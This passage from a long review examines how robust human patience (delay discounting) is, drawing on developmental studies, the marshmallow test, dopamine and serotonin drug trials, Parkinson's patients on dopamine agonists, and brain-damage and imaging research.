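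Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the fibres could contribute to growing patience. The fibre measure rose by 0.004 on average over the two years. In their model, a fibre measure 0.004 higher predicts an area under the discounting curve that is 0.004 × 1.97 ≈ 0.008 larger two years later. The area actually grew by 0.05 on average, so maturing fibres would explain only about a sixth of the growth, even if the whole association were causal.

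Several brain connections also mature together, and they may have opposite effects on patience. Most of those that van den Bos and colleagues examined were stronger in older participants, including the one between the striatum and the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. After adjusting for age, they found that people with a stronger amygdala connection discounted more steeply (r = 0.65). If both connections affect patience, growing up strengthens one that increases it and one that reduces it, so their effects would partly cancel out. A drug or gene that altered only one of them could still have a large effect.

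*Strength of Structural and Functional Frontostriatal Connectivity Predicts Self-Control* reports that the strength of frontostriatal connections predicts self-control in healthy older people, and cites evidence that white matter in related pathways is in poorer condition at older ages. If patience depended heavily on these pathways, it should fall noticeably in old age. The studies that found a U-shaped pattern suggest that it might, but the meta-analysis found almost no average change across adulthood. The pathways may have only a modest effect, or savings and experience may make up for their decline.

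### What early patience predicts

In the psychologist Walter Mischel's "marshmallow test", a preschool child sits alone with a treat and can get a larger one by waiting for an adult to return. Shoda, Mischel and Peake reported in 1990 that children who had waited longer went on to score higher on the SAT, an American college entrance test, with correlations of 0.57 for maths and 0.42 for verbal scores. But these correlations came from only 35 children, nearly all with links to Stanford University. Because the sample was so small, the 95% confidence interval for the maths correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.8.

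Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018), in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, studied a more varied sample of 918 American children who took a seven-minute version of the test at age four and a half. They focused on the 552 whose mothers had no college degree, because most of the other children waited the full seven minutes, so the test couldn't measure differences among them. In this group, a child who waited one standard deviation longer scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on reading and maths at 15. Controlling for family background, home environment and early cognitive ability reduced the difference to 0.08. Also controlling for ability and behaviour at the time of the test reduced it to 0.05, which was not statistically significant. Waiting time did not significantly predict behaviour problems at 15, even without controls.

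Children who could wait at least 20 seconds had most of the remaining advantage. The table shows how much each group's achievement at age 15 differed, in standard deviations, from that of children who waited less than 20 seconds.

| Time waited | Share of children | No controls | Background controls | Controls for ability and behaviour too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds to 2 minutes | 16% | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
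| 2 to 7 minutes | 16% | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Full 7 minutes | 45% | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

With background controlled for, children who waited the full seven minutes did no better than those who waited between 20 seconds and two minutes. A long time horizon can't easily explain this pattern. Very short waits may instead reflect trouble controlling impulses or following instructions, or doubt that the adult will come back.

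Neuroscience News' *Is the marshmallow test still valid?* describes a less pessimistic reanalysis by the economist Armin Falk and colleagues, who see the newer data as confirming that early differences in personality are important indicators of later success. The two sides largely agree that children who wait do better on average, but disagree about how to interpret the controls. Controlling for ability at age four and a half could hide part of the benefit of patience, because patient children may have learned more by then.

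The associations were also weak when these children were 26. Among 702 of them, waiting time correlated at 0.17 with years of education and −0.17 with body mass index. With controls for demographic differences, the association with education fell to 0.04. With every control included, the associations were −0.01 for education and −0.07 for body mass index, and neither was statistically significant. Waiting time didn't predict earnings, debt, depression, drug use or contact with the police, even without controls.

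Discounting in adolescence predicts some later behaviour. Dali and colleagues found that teenagers with a 2.7-fold higher discount rate (k) were about 7% more likely to start smoking over a given period, which is a small effect for such a large difference.

The estimates with the most controls best approximate the effect of making a child more patient without changing anything else, and they are close to zero. But they measure how patience affects a person's life, not how strongly patience depends on any one part of the brain. Patience could be very sensitive to a brain parameter and still have little effect on school results.

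### Why development can't isolate one cause

Between the ages of 8 and 25, people get better at planning, learn how money works and often start to earn it, and many of their brain connections mature. Any one of these changes, or several together, could have caused the 20% fall in k that Dali and colleagues observed.

Patience can also grow without any parameter changing. For example, a temporal-difference learner comes to value a tone that predicts a reward even though its γ stays fixed. A child who has often seen saving bring rewards might similarly become more willing to save. The gradual growth of patience therefore shows that learning and maturation could build it over years, but not how much patience would change if someone altered one parameter in an adult.

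Training a single skill might help separate the causes of changes in patience. In *Cognitive control training with domain-general response inhibition does not change children's brains*, children with better cognitive control chose delayed rewards slightly more often (a correlation of about 0.16), but training children to hold back responses changed neither their brains nor their behaviour. Response inhibition may have little to do with patience, as van den Bos and colleagues found no significant relationship between discounting and the ability to stop a movement. The training may also have been too weak to improve cognitive control, in which case the study couldn't show the extent to which patience depends on cognitive control.

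## Drug experiments in healthy volunteers

Taking a drug is closer to changing one parameter in a working human brain than growing up or training is. A pill can alter a person's dopamine or serotonin within hours, while their genes, income and education stay the same. In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the drug or a placebo, or the order in which each person gets both, so a consistent difference in patience should come from the drug. In healthy people, raising dopamine changes patience only slightly on average. Lowering serotonin may change it more, but the estimate is very uncertain.

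### How the drugs work

Dopamine carries signals between neurons by binding to receptors, mainly of two families called D1 and D2. An agonist activates receptors and an antagonist blocks them. Researchers also use "agonist" loosely for drugs that increase dopamine. These include L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine; d-amphetamine, which increases the dopamine between neurons; and tolcapone, which slows the breakdown of dopamine.

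Precursor depletion instead reduces the brain's supply of a raw material. The brain makes serotonin from tryptophan, an amino acid found in food. In tryptophan depletion, volunteers take a mixture of other amino acids, and their brains make less serotonin for several hours.

None of these methods changes only one thing. The drugs spread through the whole brain, and some act on several chemicals at once. Even amisulpride, a fairly selective D2 blocker, also blocks one type of serotonin receptor.

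### The 2025 meta-analysis

In *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans*, Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues (2025) combined 68 dopamine studies and 39 serotonin studies of how healthy adults respond to reward and punishment. Only 12 of the dopamine studies and at most nine of the serotonin studies measured discounting.

The results are standardized mean differences (SMDs), the difference between two group averages divided by the spread between individuals. Raising dopamine reduced discounting by 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.14), and raising serotonin reduced it by 0.35 (0.02 to 0.67).

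We can convert each SMD into the chance that a random person from the drug group is more patient than a random person from the placebo group. If patience follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, that chance is Φ(SMD/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The chance is 50% for a drug with no effect, 52% for the dopamine estimate and 60% for the serotonin estimate.

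An SMD can also be converted into a change in the half-value delay if we know how widely k varies between people. One standard deviation was roughly a fourfold difference in k among the European teenagers Dali and colleagues followed, and an eightfold difference in *Learning From Loss After Risk*. Using the eightfold figure, an SMD of 0.35 multiplies the half-value delay by 8^0.35, or about 2.1. The table gives the estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets.

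| | Chance that the drugged person is more patient | Half-value delay multiplied by (fourfold spread) | Half-value delay multiplied by (eightfold spread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised dopamine | 52% (50–54%) | 1.12 (1.01–1.21) | 1.18 (1.02–1.34) |
| Raised serotonin | 60% (51–68%) | 1.6 (1.03–2.5) | 2.1 (1.04–4.0) |

With the eightfold spread, more dopamine would lengthen a half-value delay of 190 days to about 224 days, and more serotonin would lengthen the same delay to about 390 days. The dopamine effect is far too small to suggest a fragile horizon, even at the top of its interval. The serotonin interval runs from almost no change to a fourfold change, so it's compatible with either a robust or a fragile horizon.

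### What the averages combine

Mkrtchian and colleagues assumed that raising and lowering a neuromodulator have equal and opposite effects, so they reversed the sign of every antagonist result. For example, if a dopamine blocker made people 0.2 standard deviations less patient, they counted that as evidence that more dopamine makes people 0.2 standard deviations more patient.

This would be reasonable if dopamine affected patience in a straight line, but the discounting studies give some reason to doubt that. In the ten agonist studies, the drugs made people slightly more patient (an SMD of 0.10). In the two antagonist studies, the drugs, if anything, also made people more patient (an SMD of 0.14, with an interval that included zero). Reversing the sign of the antagonist results made them partly cancel the agonist results in the average, although both kinds of drug may have increased patience.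 An average like this can make patience look less sensitive to dopamine than it is.

The dopamine result also depends on how one classifies low doses. Neurons that release dopamine have D2 receptors of their own, called autoreceptors, which detect dopamine and reduce further release. A low dose of a D2 blocker may act mainly on these autoreceptors and so raise dopamine. Mkrtchian and colleagues therefore counted some low-dose blockers as agonists and some low-dose agonists as blockers. When they classified every drug by its usual action instead, the effect on discounting became negligible.

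Some of the dopamine studies offered a choice between a small reward for little effort and a larger one for more effort, which doesn't measure patience. Exploratory analyses suggested that dopamine mainly affected these choices, so its average effect on patience may be even smaller than 0.08.

The serotonin studies of discounting all used delays. Most of the serotonin studies in the meta-analysis lowered serotonin by tryptophan depletion, and the discounting result held when Mkrtchian and colleagues analysed those studies alone. In one trial they cite, Schweighofer and colleagues (2008) reported that low serotonin increased discounting of delayed rewards. The evidence that less serotonin makes people less patient is therefore stronger than the evidence that more serotonin makes them more patient. Mkrtchian and colleagues think serotonin may raise the discount factor γ, as Doya proposed.

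Researchers disagree about how strongly depletion affects serotonin in the brain, and some think the effect is mild. If they are right, the serotonin result is more worrying than its size suggests, because a small change in the parameter would have produced a moderate change in patience.

### Blocking dopamine

The most consistent finding in individual trials is that selective blockers of the dopamine D2 receptor make people more willing to wait. *Toward a Unifying Account of Dopamine's Role in Cost-Benefit Decision Making* (Soutschek, Jetter and Tobler, 2022) reviewed five human studies of these drugs. Four found this effect, and the fifth found no significant effect. Rats mostly respond the other way. *Impulsive actions and choices in laboratory animals and humans* lists many experiments in which dopamine blockers made rats choose the smaller, sooner reward more often.

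Weber, Beck-Schimmer and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine D2/3- and μ-opioid receptor antagonists reduce cue-induced responding and reward impulsivity*, gave 41 people 400 mg of amisulpride and 40 others a placebo. About three hours later, the participants answered the Monetary Choice Questionnaire with imaginary money. The amisulpride group chose the immediate reward less often, by about 0.58 standard deviations. If k also fell by 0.58 standard deviations, the half-value delay became two to three times longer. Amisulpride also lowered mood, but the difference in patience remained after the researchers controlled for this.

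That is close to a fragile horizon, but with 40 people in each group, the data would fit any effect from about 0.1 to 1.0 standard deviations. The dose was also strong. It usually occupies 50% to 80% of D2 receptors, which is probably a larger change than the ordinary differences between healthy people.

Erfanian Abdoust, Froböse and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine and acetylcholine have distinct roles in delay- and effort-based decision-making*, tested 62 people on separate days with a placebo and with 2 mg of haloperidol, another D2 blocker. Testing the same people twice removes most of the noise from differences between individuals. Haloperidol lowered the natural logarithm of k by 0.63, which makes the half-value delay about 1.9 times as long (e^0.63, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 3.0).

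Yet the participants chose the later reward 72% of the time on both haloperidol and placebo. The drug made their choices depend less on the length of the delay. It may also have made their choices more random, which would have pulled the rate back towards 50%, though the evidence for this was weak. A fitted parameter can therefore change nearly twofold while the overall rate of patient choices stays the same.

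Two effects of a drug can also cancel out within a single decision. *A process model account of the role of dopamine in intertemporal choice* reanalyses an experiment in which a D2 blocker seemed to have no effect on discounting. The reanalysis used response times as well as choices, and modelled each decision as evidence building up until it favours one option strongly enough. The blocker gave differences in reward size more influence, which favoured waiting, but it also shifted people's starting bias towards the immediate reward. Patience looked robust only because these two changes were about equal, and a different drug or dose might change one more than the other.

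### Raising dopamine

Researchers have reached three different conclusions from three trials of L-dopa at similar doses. In *Dopamine, Time, and Impulsivity in Humans*, Pine, Shiner and colleagues (2010) gave volunteers 150 mg of L-dopa, 1.5 mg of haloperidol and a placebo on separate days. Each person made 220 choices between sums of £1 to £150 delayed by a week to a year, and was paid for one choice per session on the promised date. L-dopa made them discount more steeply and choose the sooner reward more often, while haloperidol had no significant effect. The results come from only 13 people.

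Petzold, Kienast and colleagues (*Baseline impulsivity may moderate L-DOPA effects on value-based decision-making*, 2019) gave 87 adults 150 mg of L-dopa and a smaller booster dose, and also used real payments. They found no average effect on discounting. Pine's trial had only 13 people, so an effect had to be nearly three times as large to be reliably detected. This made its result much more likely to be a fluke or an overestimate.

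In the third trial, L-dopa made people slightly more patient, the opposite of Pine's result. Smith, Theis and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine and Temporal Discounting*, preregistered the trial and tested 76 people on both 150 mg of L-dopa and a placebo. *Dopamine increases willingness to wait for rewards* (2025), a University of Cologne press release about the trial, reports that impulsivity fell by about 20%. If that means a 20% lower k, the half-value delay grew by 25%. This is probably the best single estimate for L-dopa, and it's roughly in line with the meta-analysis.

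Results for d-amphetamine conflict too. In a trial by de Wit and colleagues (2002) with 36 people, 20 mg increased patience but 10 mg did not. Acheson and de Wit (2008) found no effect at 20 mg. *Pharmacological Modulation of Temporal Discounting* (Sarmiento, Ríos-Flórez and colleagues, 2023) reviews both trials and studies of other drugs. In those studies, tolcapone increased patience, while the antidepressant bupropion and low doses of pramipexole, which activates D2 and D3 receptors, had no effect.

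### Why the results might conflict

Many researchers suspect that patience follows an inverted U, peaking at a medium level of dopamine and falling on either side. The same pill could then have opposite effects on different people. Suppose patience peaks when dopamine is at 5 on some scale, and the half-value delay is half as long at 4 or 6 as it is at 5. A pill that adds one unit would double the half-value delay of a person who starts at 4 and halve that of a person who starts at 5. Their average change on a logarithmic scale would be zero, even though each person's delay changed by a factor of two.

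Petzold and colleagues looked for this pattern by asking participants beforehand how impulsive they were. In the lighter half of the sample, where a fixed dose should have more effect, L-dopa tended to make impulsive people more patient and less impulsive people less patient. But this effect only just reached significance (P = 0.048), and it was not significant in the full sample (P = 0.12). The researchers also analysed three other tasks, which made it more likely that at least one result would be positive by chance.

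Smith and colleagues found no such pattern when they used impulsivity, working memory and blink rate as stand-ins for a person's usual dopamine level. This is only weak evidence against an inverted U, because these measures may not track dopamine well. Erfanian Abdoust and colleagues cite a study in which working memory and impulsivity were unrelated to how much dopamine people's brains could make.

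Individual responses to a drug are hard to measure directly because, as the retest studies showed, a person's measured k often changes several-fold between sessions without any drug. To separate a real response from this noise, researchers would have to test each person several times on the drug and several times on the placebo.

An inverted U also doesn't easily explain why L-dopa and D2 blockers can both make people more patient on average. L-dopa should increase patience and D2 blockers should reduce it if most people have too little dopamine for maximum patience, and the reverse should happen if most have too much. Different trials might have recruited different kinds of people, but it would be odd for the D2 blocker trials to have so consistently recruited people with too much dopamine.

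A low dose of a D2 blocker may raise dopamine, as L-dopa does, by blocking autoreceptors, which could resolve the conflict. Wagner, Clos and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic Modulation of Human Intertemporal Choice*, also tested 2 mg of haloperidol. According to the review *Balancing Risk and Reward*, they found fewer impulsive choices and attributed this to blocked autoreceptors and increased dopamine release.

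Erfanian Abdoust and colleagues used the same drug and dose and found a similar effect, but concluded the opposite, that haloperidol had reduced dopamine signalling. They point to a brain-imaging study in which this dose occupied a large share of the D2 receptors in the striatum. Their participants also felt less alert on haloperidol, whereas drugs that raise dopamine tend to make people more alert. Haloperidol also made participants less willing to accept hard physical effort for a larger reward, which they did in 74% of choices, down from 79%. Losing dopamine similarly makes rats less willing to work. These arguments seem stronger than the case for the autoreceptor account, though the effort task always came before the delay task, so drug levels may have differed between the two tasks.

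Soutschek and colleagues propose that D1 receptors give benefits more weight, while activity at D2 receptors makes drawbacks such as effort more acceptable and also favours rewards that are close at hand. Blocking D2 receptors would then weaken the pull of immediate money and make people more patient. In an effort task, where both rewards are equally close, it would mainly make hard work less acceptable. This fits both haloperidol results from Erfanian Abdoust and colleagues.

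Soutschek and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation of why effortful rewards count as close is speculative. The reanalysis of response times also contradicts part of their account, since the D2 blocker strengthened the starting bias towards immediate rewards instead of weakening it. The broader idea that one drug can push the same choice in two directions has better support than the specific role they assign to each receptor.

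### How much the small effects show

The dopamine trials are moderately good evidence that human patience is robust to ordinary changes in dopamine. Natural differences between people also support this. *Individual Differences in Dopamine Are Associated with Reward Discounting in Clinical Groups* reports that differences in D2-like receptors, measured by brain scans in 144 healthy adults, were not associated with discounting of delayed money.

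Safe single doses cover only a narrow range. Weber and colleagues chose 400 mg of amisulpride partly because higher doses can cause movement problems, and blocking more than 90% of D2 receptors would take at least 800 mg. Soutschek and colleagues note that many trials use doses near the minimum needed to block receptors on the receiving neurons. If patience changes abruptly beyond some threshold, these trials could easily miss it. Few compare several doses, which would be the obvious way to look for a threshold.

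A drug can also change dopamine without changing γ, the parameter that sets the time horizon. For example, a drug that strengthened both phases of Campbell's dopamine circuit equally would leave γ unchanged, so a null result would not show how sensitive patience is to γ. The trials measure how patience responds to particular drugs, and they are informative about γ only to the extent that those drugs change it.

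Money questionnaires may miss changes in how people behave. Adults know what $100 is worth and may have firm views about saving, so they could give much the same answers even if a drug made waiting in a queue feel unbearable. Pine and colleagues gave nearly all their participants the same set of choices in every session, and people who remember their earlier answers may repeat them. Mkrtchian and colleagues also cite a trial by Worbe and colleagues (2014), whose title reports that serotonin depletion causes "waiting impulsivity" in a reaction-time task. This result suggests that a drug's effects can depend on what people are waiting for, though acting too soon in such a task may have little to do with planning for next year.

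The trials also last only hours. Over a longer period, relearning could enlarge a drug's effect, or slow compensation could shrink it.

Finally, a healthy brain may tolerate a change that a damaged one would not. In *Aberrant striatal firing mediates impulsive decision-making in a mouse model*, mice chose between a small reward now and a larger one after up to nine seconds. The drug pramipexole did not alter discounting in healthy mice, but it made mice with a version of Parkinson's disease choose the larger, later reward less often. The two groups had discounted similarly before the drug, so measuring their patience without it would not have shown which group was more sensitive to it.

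## Patients and brain damage

Mental illness, years of medication and brain damage can disturb a brain much more than a single safe dose of a drug. Patients tend to discount future rewards more steeply than healthy people, but the average differences are moderate and their causes are unclear. The strongest case for a fragile time horizon comes from drugs for Parkinson's disease, which lead some patients to gamble, shop or eat compulsively.

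### How patients differ from healthy people

One meta-analysis pooled 43 studies that compared how people with psychiatric disorders and healthy controls discount money. Others cover drug addiction and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). *Delay Discounting in Established and Proposed Behavioral Addictions* (Weinsztok, Brassard and colleagues, 2021) pooled 28 comparisons for gambling disorder. The table gives the SMD for each condition, and positive numbers mean steeper discounting. The last column assumes that the average control has a half-value delay of 190 days and that people one standard deviation apart differ eightfold in k.

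| Condition | SMD | Chance that a random patient discounts more steeply than a random control | Half-value delay of the average patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling disorder | 0.82 | 72% | 35 days |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.68 | 68% | 46 days |
| Drug addiction | 0.67 | 68% | 47 days |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.60 | 66% | 55 days |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 63% | 73 days |
| ADHD | 0.43 | 62% | 78 days |
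| Depression | 0.37 | 60% | 88 days |
| Anorexia | −0.30 | 42% | 355 days |

Each of these differences is smaller than the ordinary spread among healthy people. Some are probably overestimates, because small studies tended to report larger differences. *Errors in Data Set and Effect Sizes for 1 Study* (Amlung, 2023) also reported mistakes in the data for one of the 43 studies. A single study can change an estimate substantially. Weinsztok and colleagues' SMD for internet gaming disorder fell from 0.89 to between 0.5 and 0.6 when they left out one study.

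*Impairment in delay discounting in schizophrenia and schizoaffective disorder* (Brown, Hart and colleagues, 2018) compared 51 people with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder with 88 healthy controls. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the patients' k was about six times higher. But k also varied far more among the patients, so if both groups follow bell curves on that scale, about 30% of the patients were more patient than the average control.

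The differences look even smaller outside clinics. In *Evaluation of delay discounting as a transdiagnostic research domain criteria indicator* (2023), Levitt, Oshri and colleagues gave the Monetary Choice Questionnaire to 1,388 adults from the general community and screened them for eight conditions. People who screened positive for problems with tobacco, cannabis or other drugs, or for depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or ADHD, discounted more steeply. Yet each of these conditions accounted for only 0.3% to 1.4% of the variation in discounting, and problem drinking was not significantly associated with it.

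Many people had several of these conditions at once. When Levitt and colleagues modelled all of them together, only tobacco, cannabis and depression still had significant links with discounting. A difference found in a study of ADHD alone might therefore come from smoking. But the participants had milder symptoms than most clinical patients, so severe illness could still have effects of its own.

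Bailey, Romeu and Finn (2021), in *The problems with delay discounting*, argue that steep discounting is not at the core of any disorder, because it is only modestly related to mental illness and not specific to any form of it. We would expect this lack of specificity if choosing patiently depends on several abilities. Illnesses that disrupt attention, memory, mood or trust in the future could then all make people less patient, even if none of them altered anything like γ.

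### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

Steep discounting could lead to illness, illness could cause steep discounting, or something else could cause both. In rats, the first two both happen with cocaine. Rats that discount steeply start taking the drug more readily, and exposure to it makes rats choose more impulsively long afterwards.

Intelligence and medication complicate the human comparisons. In the study by Brown and colleagues, people with schizophrenia had an average IQ of 92, against 108 for controls, and a 15-point difference in IQ was associated with a roughly 1.6-fold difference in k. After adjustment for IQ, medication, smoking and other factors, schizophrenia was still associated with a k about four times higher, but bipolar disorder was no longer significantly associated with k.

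Nearly nine in ten of the people with schizophrenia took antipsychotics, most of which block D2 receptors. D2 blockers tend to make healthy volunteers more patient, so the medication may have hidden part of the illness's effect. In one of Brown's models, antipsychotics were associated with shallower discounting. But with so few unmedicated patients, the effects of the drugs are hard to separate from those of the disorder.

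A patient may also have good reasons not to wait. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* (Story, Moutoussis and Dolan, 2016) suggests that people who are ill discount steeply because they see waiting as burdensome or the future as uncertain. Someone who expects to be in hospital next month, or doubts that the money will come, could take $60 today rather than wait for more, even with an ordinary discount factor.

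Illness can also be associated with more patience, as in anorexia. People with anorexia repeatedly put a distant goal ahead of immediate food, and they may carry that habit over to decisions about money. So not every disorder is damage to a system that normally keeps people patient.

### Dopamine agonists in Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease gradually kills neurons that make dopamine, which leaves patients slow and stiff. Many take dopamine agonists, which directly activate D2 and D3 receptors. Some of these patients then develop an impulse control disorder, such as binge eating or compulsive gambling, shopping or sexual behaviour.

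Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, interviewed 411 patients every year for up to five years. Of those who had no impulse control disorder at the start, an estimated 46% developed one within five years. The figure was 52% for patients who had ever taken a dopamine agonist (95% confidence interval 42% to 62%) and 12% for those who never had (5% to 30%). Higher agonist doses and longer treatment were each associated with more disorders, while L-dopa had no strong association with them. After patients stopped taking agonists, the disorders gradually resolved.

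This looks a lot like fragility, because one class of drug, acting mainly on one family of receptors, seems to change how people run their lives. The change depends on the dose and often reverses. Doctors chose which patients took agonists instead of assigning them at random, but other evidence also points to the drugs as the cause. *Dopaminergic Neurotransmission in Patients With Parkinson's Disease and Impulse Control Disorders* reports that impulse control disorders are about as common in untreated patients as in healthy people. *Nigrostriatal Dopaminergic Denervation Does Not Promote Impulsive Choice in the Rat* (Magnard, Vachez and colleagues, 2018) found that destroying the main dopamine pathway affected by Parkinson's did not make rats choose impulsively.

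Recovery is less certain than the five-year study implies. *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson and RBD* (2019) found impulsive behaviours in 19% of patients with early Parkinson's disease, and many persisted or got worse. According to *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease* (Kon, Ueno and colleagues, 2018), only four earlier reports covered how often patients recover. Agonists leave the body within days, so a recovery that took months would suggest that patients had learned habits that outlasted the drug, but yearly interviews can't show how long recovery took.

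### Are these patients short-sighted?

A person can have an impulse control disorder without having a short time horizon. They might gamble more because winning has become more exciting, while caring about next year as much as ever. To find out whether a patient's time horizon has shortened, researchers have to measure discounting itself.

The most informative experiment compared 14 Parkinson's patients who had impulse control disorders with 14 who did not, testing each patient both on and off their agonists. The patients made repeated choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, with feedback after each choice. Agonists made the patients with disorders choose more impulsively (P = 0.02) but had no significant effect on the others (P = 0.37). The difference between the two groups' responses was also significant, which is better evidence than the two separate results. But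 the groups were small, and the researchers picked the first group because its members had already reacted badly to agonists.

*Intertemporal choice in Parkinson's disease* reports that patients with no obvious impulse control disorder had a k more than three times that of healthy controls. Their k was about as high after 12 hours without agonists as on them. The disease itself may have made these patients less patient, or 12 hours may be too short for the effects of long-term treatment to wear off. Either way, a person's discount rate can be several times the normal rate without compulsive gambling or shopping.

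A 2026 review, *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease*, reports that patients with impulse control disorders discounted food and money more steeply than usual. But patients with compulsive sexual behaviour were more willing than other patients or healthy people to wait for a longer look at erotic pictures. A drug that simply lowered γ would make people less willing to wait for any reward. Agonists may instead raise the value of particular rewards, which could make a patient look impatient or patient depending on which reward comes later.

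*Impulse Control Disorder in Parkinson's Disease* (Martini, Dal Lago and colleagues, 2018) pooled 25 studies of medicated Parkinson's patients with and without impulse control disorders. Patients with these disorders rated themselves as much more impulsive (a standardised mean difference of 0.79), but the difference on tasks involving decisions about rewards was smaller and less certain (0.42, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.82). They also had more depression and anxiety, and more trouble switching between rules. A large change in behaviour can therefore accompany a modest change in measured choices, perhaps because several smaller problems add up.

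### What protects most treated patients

At any one time, most people on agonists don't have an impulse control disorder. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found signs of such a disorder in 15% of 253 patients taking agonists and 7% of 217 patients not taking them. This is compatible with Corvol's much higher five-year figure. A constant risk of about 13% a year would affect half of all patients within five years, but fewer would have a disorder at any one time because some would recover before others fell ill.

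Estimates also vary by place and definition. Wang, Wei and Xiao (2016), in *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients*, found these disorders in 4% of 217 patients in Shanghai. About 45% of the patients in *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study* reported at least one impulsive behaviour, but this European survey also counted excessive hobbies and overuse of Parkinson's medication.

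A low dose is one obvious source of protection. *Clinical characteristics of impulse control and related disorders in Chinese Parkinson’s disease* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2017) linked these behaviours to agonist doses above 1 mg a day. However, a gradual relationship between dose and risk across a group can hide abrupt changes in individuals. Suppose each patient develops a disorder above a personal threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly from 1 to 5 units. Raising everyone's dose from 2 to 3 units would increase the share with a disorder from 25% to 50%, even though each affected patient had changed abruptly.

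According to *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, patients with these disorders in a Spanish study had developed Parkinson's younger and were more likely to have had an impulse control disorder before. Marín-Lahoz, Pagonabarraga and colleagues (2018), in *Parkinson's Disease*, concluded that impulsivity makes these disorders more severe but does not cause them.

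Some of the protection may lie outside the brain. *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson and RBD* found that mood and support networks affect how severe the disorders become. A spouse who manages the bank account, for example, could prevent most of the harm from gambling without making the patient less eager to gamble. This kind of buffering protects the patient's behaviour rather than their discount rate.

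The state of the brain probably matters too. One hypothesis is that a dose large enough to restore the badly damaged movement circuits overstimulates the reward circuits, which the disease has damaged less. Suppose dopamine signalling has fallen to 30% of normal in the movement circuits and 80% in the reward circuits. A drug that adds 70 percentage points to both would bring the first to 100% but the second to 150%. Healthy people's reward circuits may never reach that level in daily life, so the drug would move a parameter well outside its ordinary range. By the definition used so far, a several-fold change in patience under those conditions would not make the horizon fragile, although an engineer could easily set a parameter that far from its intended value.

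### Prefrontal damage and stimulation

Brain damage offers a different test because an injury can destroy part of a circuit. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, helps people judge what rewards are worth. In 2010, Sellitto and colleagues studied a handful of patients with damage in an overlapping area, the medial orbitofrontal cortex. These patients discounted money, food and vouchers more steeply than healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere. But in 2005, Fellows and Farah found that patients with ventromedial damage discounted normally, although they looked less far ahead when thinking about their own futures.

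Such small studies can easily disagree, because no two injuries remove quite the same tissue. They do suggest that a person can lose a good deal of this area without losing all concern for the future. (People with amnesia from hippocampal damage can also discount money normally.)

Magnetic stimulation can disrupt a brain region for a few minutes in healthy people. In 2010, Figner and colleagues used it on the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the side of the frontal lobes, in about 50 volunteers. Disrupting the left side, but not the right, made people choose immediate rewards more often. The effect disappeared when both rewards were in the future, and the stimulation did not change how people rated the value of immediate or delayed rewards.

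If the stimulation had raised people's discount rate, their ratings should have changed too. It seems more likely that they still knew the later reward was better but were worse at acting on that knowledge. A fault in one part of a system can therefore make it less patient even when the part that values the future works normally.

In *No Effect of Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation on Intertemporal Decision-Making*, Seinstra, Wojtecki and colleagues (2016) tested 40 Parkinson's patients with electrodes implanted in the subthalamic nucleus, a region linked to both the prefrontal cortex and the striatum. Stimulation had no effect on the patients' discounting, but they were split into four groups, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

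### Many regions, but not separate systems

A popular theory holds that one brain system pushes people towards immediate rewards and another restrains them. *A meta-analysis of neural systems underlying delay discounting* (Lakhani, Souther and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 brain-imaging studies of 3,235 people. If the theory were right, the system that pushes towards immediate rewards should be more active when people choose the sooner reward, and the restraining system should be more active when they choose the later one.

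The studies didn't reliably show either pattern. The main region that was more active when people chose the later reward was in the motor cortex, apparently because most of the studies behind this result had people press the button for that choice with a different finger. Brain activity did reliably track how much a delayed reward was worth to the person. Of the 24 sets of results on this question, 62.5% included a peak in or near the same part of the striatum, and 46% included one in or near the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

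Two other networks, which include the lateral prefrontal cortex and the insula, were more active during the task than at rest or in simpler tasks. Parts of them were also more active when a choice was difficult. So at least three networks take part in these decisions, and none of them can be described simply as the network for patient choices.

This doesn't show that one network can compensate for the loss of another. If patient choices need all three, damage to any one could disrupt patience, so relying on more networks would make patience more vulnerable to injury. Imaging also can't show which active regions a decision depends on, so even small studies of damage and stimulation are useful.

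### Dopamine in patients and healthy adults

Some of the best evidence that healthy brains are better buffered than damaged ones comes from scans of the dopamine system. In the 144 healthy adults described earlier, differences in D2-like receptors were not associated with discounting. *Individual Differences in Dopamine Are Associated with Reward Discounting in Clinical Groups* also combined 12 samples, totalling 307 people, and found that dopamine measures were correlated with discounting in patients. The table shows some of the correlations, with the number of people in brackets. A negative correlation means people with more dopamine activity or more receptors discounted less steeply.

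| Patients | Dopamine measure | Correlation in patients | Correlation in healthy controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling disorder | D2-like receptors | −0.70 (12) | −0.01 (12) |
| Gambling disorder | Dopamine release | −0.89 (12) | 0.15 (12) |
| Methamphetamine use | D2-like receptors | −0.34 (27) | −0.18 (27) |
| Obesity | D2-like receptors | 0.56 (23) | −0.05 (19) |
| Parkinson's disease | Dopamine synthesis | 0.64 (17) | no comparison |

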